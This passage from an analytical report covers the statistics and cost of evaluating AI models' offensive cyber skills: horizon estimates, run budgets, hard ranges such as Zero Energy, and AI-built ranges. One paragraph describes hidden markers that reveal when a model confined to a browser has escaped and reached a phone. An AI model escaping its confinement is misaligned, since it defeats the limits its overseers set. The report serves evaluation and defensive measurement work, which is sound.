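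AISI's suite could not show how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Its longest challenge takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed attempts at those six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every run. GPT-5.5 solved five on every run, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. The suite has nothing hard enough to show where either model's reliability begins to fall, so the estimates of their time horizons had very wide upper bounds.

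Solving five of six challenges gives a Wilson interval of about 44% to 97%, and solving all six gives 61% to 100%. Repeating each challenge many times, as AISI did, makes the result on those six more certain but does not increase the number of long challenges sampled. AISI acknowledged that other long challenges might be easier or harder for models, which would raise or lower the estimates.

AISI calculated its error bars by resampling both challenges and runs 1,000 times. This method accounts for chance in which challenges the suite includes, but it can only reuse observed results. Mythos Preview never failed a long challenge, so none of the 1,000 samples contains such a failure. The lower bounds could therefore be too high, even though the error bars already extend very far upward.

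AISI limited each run to 2.5 million tokens and used a simple agent, which kept success rates low enough to fit a curve and calculate a horizon. Without the token limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate one. In earlier work with Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the challenges it tested only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Keeping the limit fixed makes models comparable over time, but the published horizons understate what the same models can do with more resources.

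AISI recalculated its 4.7-month doubling time leaving out one model at a time and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend heavily on any one model. This check does not test the choice of challenges. Every recent model was tested on the same six long challenges, and if those happen to suit AI, the time horizons of all recent models are too high. The best evidence against this is that AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's tasks, which are mostly different. Models also improved quickly on the AISI ranges, which is further evidence, but there were only two ranges, too few to estimate a time horizon.

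### When the human times are wrong

Errors in the human times affect the results differently depending on whether they are all in the same direction. If every time is half as long as it should be, the whole curve shifts along the logarithmic scale without changing shape, and every model's 50% and 80% horizons are also half as long as they should be. Horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours at six-month intervals should have been 2, 4 and 8 hours, but the doubling time is six months in both cases.

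This may have happened in the 2025 study by Peters, which relied heavily on first-solve times. Its 6-minute horizon was far below the roughly three hours that Lyptus Research later found for newer models, but its doubling time of about five months was close to the later study's 5.7 months. An error shared across the human times would produce this pattern, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

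A shared error factor in the recorded times distorts the trend unless it is the same at every challenge length. Suppose short times are accurate but longer ones are increasingly underestimated, so that each tenfold increase in true time raises the recorded time by a factor of only 6.3 (10 to the power 0.8). A true doubling time of 5 months would appear as 6.25 months. Dropping experts who run out of time produces this kind of error because it lowers the recorded times of the longest challenges most. METR argues that the effect on its own trend is small because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. A private suite with challenges from ten minutes to 12 hours spans a factor of only 72, so this kind of error can distort its trend more.

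Random errors instead make the model's success rate appear to decline more gradually with task length. Some challenges labelled "two hours" really take 30 minutes and others take eight hours, so the results at that label mix easy and hard cases. The flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length, so the 80% horizon falls even if the 50% horizon stays the same.

In METR's data, about 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three of the task's best estimate, and about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. These spreads correspond to log standard deviations of 0.78 for timed attempts, close to the 0.8 in the earlier examples, and 1.05 for expert estimates.

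With errors as large as those in METR's estimates, the model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1 would appear to have an 80% horizon of about 23 minutes instead of 30. This assumes that the suite covers a wide range of task lengths evenly. The underestimate is larger for a model whose success drops off more sharply. If β were 2, the 80% horizon would appear to be about 38 minutes instead of 60.

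Random errors in the recorded times can also raise the 50% horizon for the strongest models. The challenges with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times someone overestimated. A model that solves them gets credit for more work than it did, and the suite has no challenges with longer times to offset the error.

METR tried to estimate the size of both effects by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The results suggest that correcting for the errors would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The correction might also raise the 80% horizons by about 20%. The extrapolation is fragile because there are no data with less error than the original times. When METR added about as much error as it believes the times already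 contain, some simulated horizons did not change and others more than doubled.

These findings are compatible with METR's earlier result that random errors barely affect the doubling time, because that result concerned a trend across many models and a huge range of task lengths. An evaluator deciding whether one new model has crossed a threshold relies on that model's own horizon.

### Comparing models on the same challenges

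Many of these problems shrink when the question is whether one model is better than another. If both attempt the same challenges, an unusually easy suite raises both scores, and the difference between them is less affected. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is:

[Var(*s*_A) + Var(*s*_B) − 2 Cov(*s*_A, *s*_B)] / *n*

Here *s*_A and *s*_B are the two models' scores on a challenge. The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same challenges. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, detecting the gap between 50% and 60% takes about 190 shared challenges, compared with two separate sets of 385. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* cites a 2025 analysis by Wang in which paired comparisons were sometimes several times more powerful than unpaired ones.

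But most private suites contain far fewer than 190 challenges. Suppose model A solves 12 of 20 challenges on one run each, and model B solves nine, all of which A also solves. Only the three challenges that A alone solved help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time by chance. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, at least six challenges would have to favour one model and none the other.

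In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight and closed models on the same 70 challenges and found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it tested, performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6. Using the same challenges for every model removes much of the noise from that comparison, but a test with 70 challenges could still miss a gap of about ten points. According to METR, the error bars for comparing models' time horizons are only a bit smaller than those for individual horizons, so it makes little sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

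A shared error in the human times also cancels when an evaluator divides one model's horizon by another's. Pairing cannot correct for a suite that favours one of the models. If 14 of the 20 challenges concern websites, a model especially good at web hacking will look better overall, and a suite with more cryptography might reverse the ranking.

### What hierarchical models add

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's package for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate success rates for individual challenges, groups of challenges and whole suites together. It is designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

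The main advantage is partial pooling, which uses results from other groups to inform the estimate for a group with little data. Suppose a model solves about 60% of challenges in most specialties, and rates vary between specialties by an amount that gives this background rate the same weight as ten challenges. If the model then solves all three reverse-engineering challenges, its raw score is 100%, but its pooled estimate is (6 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 69%. Results from more reverse-engineering challenges would gradually outweigh the background rate.

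Hierarchical models can also represent shared authors and repeated runs, so an evaluator does not have to average the data first or treat all runs as independent. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later study that also uses HiBayES, found that methods that ignore these groups can suggest false differences between models. On a benchmark of AI agents, its hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups.

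These advantages depend on assumptions that the evaluator has to choose and check. A Bayesian model needs a prior, which describes what values are plausible before anyone sees the results. Luettgau and colleagues rate the quality checks as demanding, since the evaluator has to confirm that the computation has converged and that the model fits the data. The prior usually matters little with hundreds of challenges, but with only four challenge authors, the estimate of how much authors differ depends heavily on it.

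The prior matters even more when estimating horizons beyond the longest challenge. If a model has solved all six long challenges, a Bayesian analysis still gives a finite upper bound on its horizon, which the simple fit does not. But that bound mostly reflects the evaluator's assumption about how quickly success declines with challenge length, so two reasonable evaluators could publish very different figures from the same results.

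Even for METR's much larger suite, estimates have varied widely with the statistical model used. METR's 80% horizon for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* used a Bayesian model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It gave about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 5 minutes for a task chosen at random, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. Another Bayesian model, built earlier by a statistician who works with METR, generally put the 80% horizons of the best AI models at about twice METR's figures. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated expert estimates of task length as measured times, and so mistaken errors in those estimates for real differences in difficulty. Separating the two requires more timed attempts, especially at the longest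 tasks, where METR has very few.

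## How should a fixed budget be spent, and how long does a suite stay useful?

An evaluator with a fixed budget can buy many challenges and run each one once, or buy fewer and run each one many times. If a challenge costs *A* to commission and a run costs *c*, then *n* challenges with *k* runs each cost *n*(*A* + *ck*). A budget of *B* therefore pays for *B*/(*A* + *ck*) challenges. Putting that number into the earlier formula for the variance of the average score gives:

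(σ_b² + σ_w²/*k*)(*A* + *ck*) / *B*

As before, σ_b² is the variation between challenges and σ_w² the variation between runs. After multiplying out, only two terms in the numerator depend on *k*: *c*σ_b²*k*, which grows with the number of runs, and *A*σ_w²/*k*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs is:

*k* = √(*A*σ_w² / (*c*σ_b²))

The best number of runs per challenge does not depend on the size of the budget. For example, if a challenge costs £10,800, as before, a run costs £50, σ_b² is 0.15 and σ_w² is 0.09, the best number is about 11.

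That answer assumes the evaluator will test only one model. The evaluator pays for a challenge once but pays for runs with every new model, so for *M* models it should divide *A* by *M*. With 20 models, each model's share of the £10,800 is £540, and the best number of runs falls to about 2.5. The table shows what £250,000 would buy, including the cost of the runs.

| Runs per challenge | Challenges, testing one model | Standard error | Challenges, testing 20 models | Standard error |
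|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 23 | 10.2 points | 21 | 10.7 points |
| 3 | 22 | 9.0 points | 18 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 22 | 8.7 points | 15 | 10.6 points |
| 11 | 22 | 8.5 points | 11 | 12.0 points |
| 30 | 20 | 8.7 points | 6 | 16.0 points |

When testing one model, anything from 5 to 30 runs per challenge works almost equally well. With 20 models, giving each model 11 runs per challenge would leave enough money for only 11 challenges, so a suite meant for reuse should have more challenges and fewer runs of each.

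A single run is still risky. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a study that ran the same attack scenario 100 times per agent and found success rates from 25% to 85%. If the best and worst of those agents had one run each, there would be a 36% chance that the best would not outscore the worst.

A price of £50 a run is high for a self-contained challenge. In July 2026, AISI reported average costs of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, on tasks that both models always solved. At £10 a run, the best number of runs per model is about 25 when testing one model and 6 when testing 20. The second figure is close to the five runs AISI uses. For a range that costs £295,250, the ceiling implied by the Hack The Box contract, and £100 a run, the best numbers are about 42 and 9, and AISI often does ten. AISI has not said that it chose its numbers this way, and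 no evaluator appears to have published both variances for a private suite.

### Another challenge, another expert or a harder challenge

The best way to spend extra money depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Suppose it has 20 six-hour challenges, each timed by three experts, and another £10,800 to spend. It could buy a 21st challenge or pay for 18 more timed attempts at the existing ones. For £900 more, it could buy a 24-hour challenge and rely on an expert estimate of its length.

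An evaluator that only wants to claim that one model is better than another doesn't need human solve times, so it should buy the extra challenge instead. The benefit is small, since going from 20 challenges to 21 reduces the standard error by only about 2%. The evaluator can gain more by asking for a challenge of a kind that current models sometimes solve and sometimes fail, because a challenge that both models always solve doesn't help to compare them.

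To support a claim about a trend, an evaluator needs accurate human times for the long challenges, because errors that grow with length distort the estimated doubling time. Those times are expensive to collect, since £10,800 pays for only four attempts at a 24-hour challenge. The evaluator also needs some challenges that the next model will fail, because the trend can't be measured further once the suite is saturated.

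The hardest claim to support is that a model has crossed a threshold, such as solving 80% of eight-hour challenges. A perfect score on six challenges, like Mythos Preview's on AISI's longest ones, is weak evidence for this, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 80% would solve all six 26% of the time. For the evaluator to be 95% confident that the rate is above 80%, the model would need to solve 14 out of 14. At the illustrative rates, 14 eight-hour challenges, each with three timed experts, would cost £163,800 in total.

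Ruling out a capability takes even more challenges. The model would have to fail all 29 of 29 challenges before the evaluator could be 95% confident that its success rate was below 10%, and those challenges would cost £339,300. Both calculations assume that the challenges are independent and really take about eight hours. If the times are doubtful, some of the money should first pay experts to check them.

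### How quickly models overtook AISI's ranges

How many models a suite can usefully test depends on how soon they saturate it. AISI's ranges have not lasted long. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reports that by May a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

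AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, which AISI built with SpecterOps, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it. The work took five months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

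On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the number of completed runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which led on The Last Ones in July, never solved Zero Energy.

Five months of work produced a range that clearly separated two generations of models, but every model scored either zero or 100% on it. Cost and speed still helped distinguish the two models that succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can keep measuring both after success rates reach 100%.

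A configuration error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Zero Energy has therefore not yet tested a complete attack from outside, even though an experienced supplier helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

AISI plans to reuse the network with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside and one inside. Other changes could make it harder still. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that worked poorly on its virtual machines, used software updates from before September 2026, and had nobody responding to intrusions. Changing any of these would probably cost less than designing another company network.

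### What a longer challenge buys

AISI's trend gives a rough estimate of how much longer a suite stays useful when its challenges take more time to solve. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, models should take 4.7 months longer to reach the same success rate on a challenge that takes experts twice as long. The table uses the earlier cost formula, with three timed experts.

| Expert time to solve | Cost of one challenge | Extra life compared with a six-hour challenge |
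|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 hours | £10,800 | None |
| 12 hours | £13,500 | 4.7 months |
| 24 hours | £18,900 | 9.4 months |
| 48 hours | £29,700 | 14.1 months |

The first doubling costs £2,700 and the third costs £10,800, but each adds 4.7 months to the suite's useful life. These lifetimes are probably overestimated, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already well above the trend in May. As before, the cost estimates for the longer challenges are probably too low.

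Construction time also takes up part of a challenge's useful life. A challenge that would be useful for 12 months from the order date has seven left if it takes five months to build. Buying a few challenges every quarter would let the evaluator aim each batch at tasks the newest models still fail. The evaluator should also keep running some older challenges to link new results to old ones.

A suite can also be too hard to be useful. When Irregular published *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, some recent models had mostly saturated its existing tasks, including hard ones, but no model had solved any of its new multi-step scenarios. The new scenarios left plenty of room for progress, but pass-or-fail scores on them could not rank the models of the time.

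Replacing a suite's challenges with new ones can make it useful again after models reach the top score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. The new vulnerabilities may have been harder, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training, but either way the rebuilt version leaves room to measure improvement.

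### Scoring the steps

An evaluator can learn more from a hard range by recording how far each run gets. In AISI's July tests on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on ten public challenges. In preliminary tests, no model captured any challenge's final flag. The researchers divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold, and had one AI model summarise each log and judge which checkpoints the agent had passed. The best of ten models completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, so the researchers could distinguish between models that would otherwise have been nearly tied at zero.

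Step scores also show where attacks fail. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on ranges with three vulnerable machines in a row. Kimi K3 took the first machine in 73.8% of runs and all three in 55.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, took the first in 44.3% and all three in 23.5%, so nearly half of its runs that took the first machine failed to take all three.

But 32 steps provide much less evidence than 32 separate challenges. A model that stalls at step 11 never attempts the remaining 21, some of which it might have found easy. AISI also notes that it cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long operation. Because it has few ranges, AISI treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than those from its suite of self-contained challenges.

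Checkpoints are also hard to define when a challenge has several solution paths. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose challenges with a single path, but Zero Energy has no planted path, so no author could list its steps in advance. Leaving out a planted path makes a range more realistic but harder to score in stages.

Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real phones, databases and networks without planted flaws, so it has no answer key. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), Irregular partly solves this by hiding markers in places that an attacker should not be able to see. On one phone, it installs an app with a unique name. If a model that should be confined to the browser mentions that name, it has probably escaped, whatever route it took. Human experts still have to judge much of the partial progress, which adds labour to every evaluation. FrontierCyber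 took six months to build, and Irregular has to record the exact software versions for each evaluation because an update could change the difficulty overnight.

Hints offer another way to get several measurements from one target. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives models three levels of help. On attacks inside company networks, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% with the least help to 46.3% with more specific hints, and on websites it rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. For websites, the middle level identifies the vulnerable pages, so evaluators can measure exploiting a flaw separately from finding it. An evaluator can start with hints while a challenge is too hard and remove them as models improve, without building anything new.

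Debono proposes removing the ceiling by scoring players against one another. In a challenge from June 2026, teams had to work out how a shooting game worked, then write cheats and bots to win matches. Players can always improve their bots, but a model's score would depend on its opponents, so an evaluator would have to keep the same opponents to compare results over time. Debono also says it is unclear how to apply the format to web hacking or cryptography.

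### Variants and shared targets

Software can turn one challenge into many by changing the code around the flaw. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built a tool that makes 23 variants of a challenge written in Python and runs the original solution to check that each variant still works. They applied it to 16 public challenges that earlier models could solve, and ran 13 model configurations five times on every version.

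Small changes had little effect on the average score, which was 95.1% after the tool inserted useless conditional code and 94.3% after it inserted useless functions. Combining several kinds of insertion lowered the average to 64.0%, and compressing and encrypting parts of the code lowered it to 28.4%.

The easy variants add little evidence about hacking ability, because a model that solves the original will usually solve them too. If the correlation between variants were 0.74, the value Qiu found for mathematics problems with a shared template, a family of 24 variants would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent challenges. The hard variants do separate models, but partly by how well the models untangle code. Honarvar and colleagues say the families are not meant to test new security skills. Variants are more useful for checking whether a model relies on familiar names and layouts,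 or for replacing a leaked file, though anyone who had learned the method could still use it on the replacement.

Building several challenges on one target saves more human labour. Building the target takes 20 of the 60 hours in the ledger, so if five challenges share one, not having to build four others saves 80 hours, or £12,000. The five then cost £42,000 instead of £54,000, including timing.

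However, the saving is worthwhile only if the results on the five challenges are nearly independent. By the earlier formula, they are worth 5/(1 + 4ρ) independent challenges. Dividing this by the cost shows that sharing gives more evidence per pound only when ρ is below about 0.07. Qiu found a ρ of 0.037 for tasks from the same software project, which would be low enough, but 0.2 would be too high. Sharing the tools that launch targets, reset them and check results is safer, because it saves work without making the puzzles alike. Liu, Dai and colleagues use one set of such tools for all eight of their ranges.

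### Ranges that AI builds

The largest saving may come from having AI build the challenges. Jiang and colleagues' system, RangeFactory, starts with ready-made copies of software that has publicly known flaws. AI agents attack each copy and record what the attack requires and what access it gives. Other agents link compatible flaws into a chain across a company-style network, and a final agent tries to complete the whole attack.

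The agents turned 239 usable flaws into 1,840 candidate ranges, of which 1,148 (62.4%) passed. Setting up a candidate and trying to validate it once took 16.2 minutes on average, or about 26 minutes per accepted range. These times exclude the initial attacks on individual flaws and any later retries. People need vastly more time to build a range, but Jiang and colleagues do not report the agents' cost in money.

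The final attack was an essential check. In a smaller test of 200 candidate ranges, 190 started up correctly, but the agents completed the attack in only 120. Checking only whether the machines were running would have meant accepting 70 ranges with no proven solution. Some rejected ranges may work, though, since Kimi K3 completed 12 of the 150 it tried that the original agent had failed to solve.

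Jiang and colleagues then audited a random sample of 150 accepted ranges. In four (2.7%), the flaw no longer behaved as it should, and in eight (5.3%), the recorded requirements or effects were wrong. These rates look low compared with the faults in CVE-Bench, but the audit did not search for unintended solutions, so nobody knows how many ranges have an easier route than the one known to work.

There is also less evidence than the number of ranges suggests. The 1,148 ranges contain only 287 different attack chains, each placed in four networks with different amounts of background equipment. Success rates were only about 10 percentage points lower in the largest network than in the smallest. The chains also overlap, since they draw on 213 flaws in total and each uses three, so the average flaw appears in about four chains. A model that knows a flaw from its training data has an advantage in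 every chain that includes it.

This method is best suited to producing large numbers of moderately hard ranges. RangeFactory keeps a range only if an AI agent can complete it with instructions, so it would discard any challenge that was too hard for the agent even with that help. Models without instructions still failed often, which leaves some room to measure progress. The agent was DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, so an evaluator could do similar work privately. Judging a range's content is harder to automate. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes the open problem of telling whether a generated range reflects current threats or is technically correct but too limited to be useful.

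Even if AI designed, built and fixed challenges for free, the six-hour challenge in the illustrative budget would still need £1,200 of independent review and £1,800 of expert timing. At £3,000 per challenge, the best number of runs for one model falls from 11 to 6, and £250,000 pays for 75 challenges instead of 22. The standard error would fall from 8.5 points to 4.7 if all 75 were independent. But if they were in groups of five, each built around one flaw, with a ρ of 0.2, they would give only about as much precision as 42 independent challenges.
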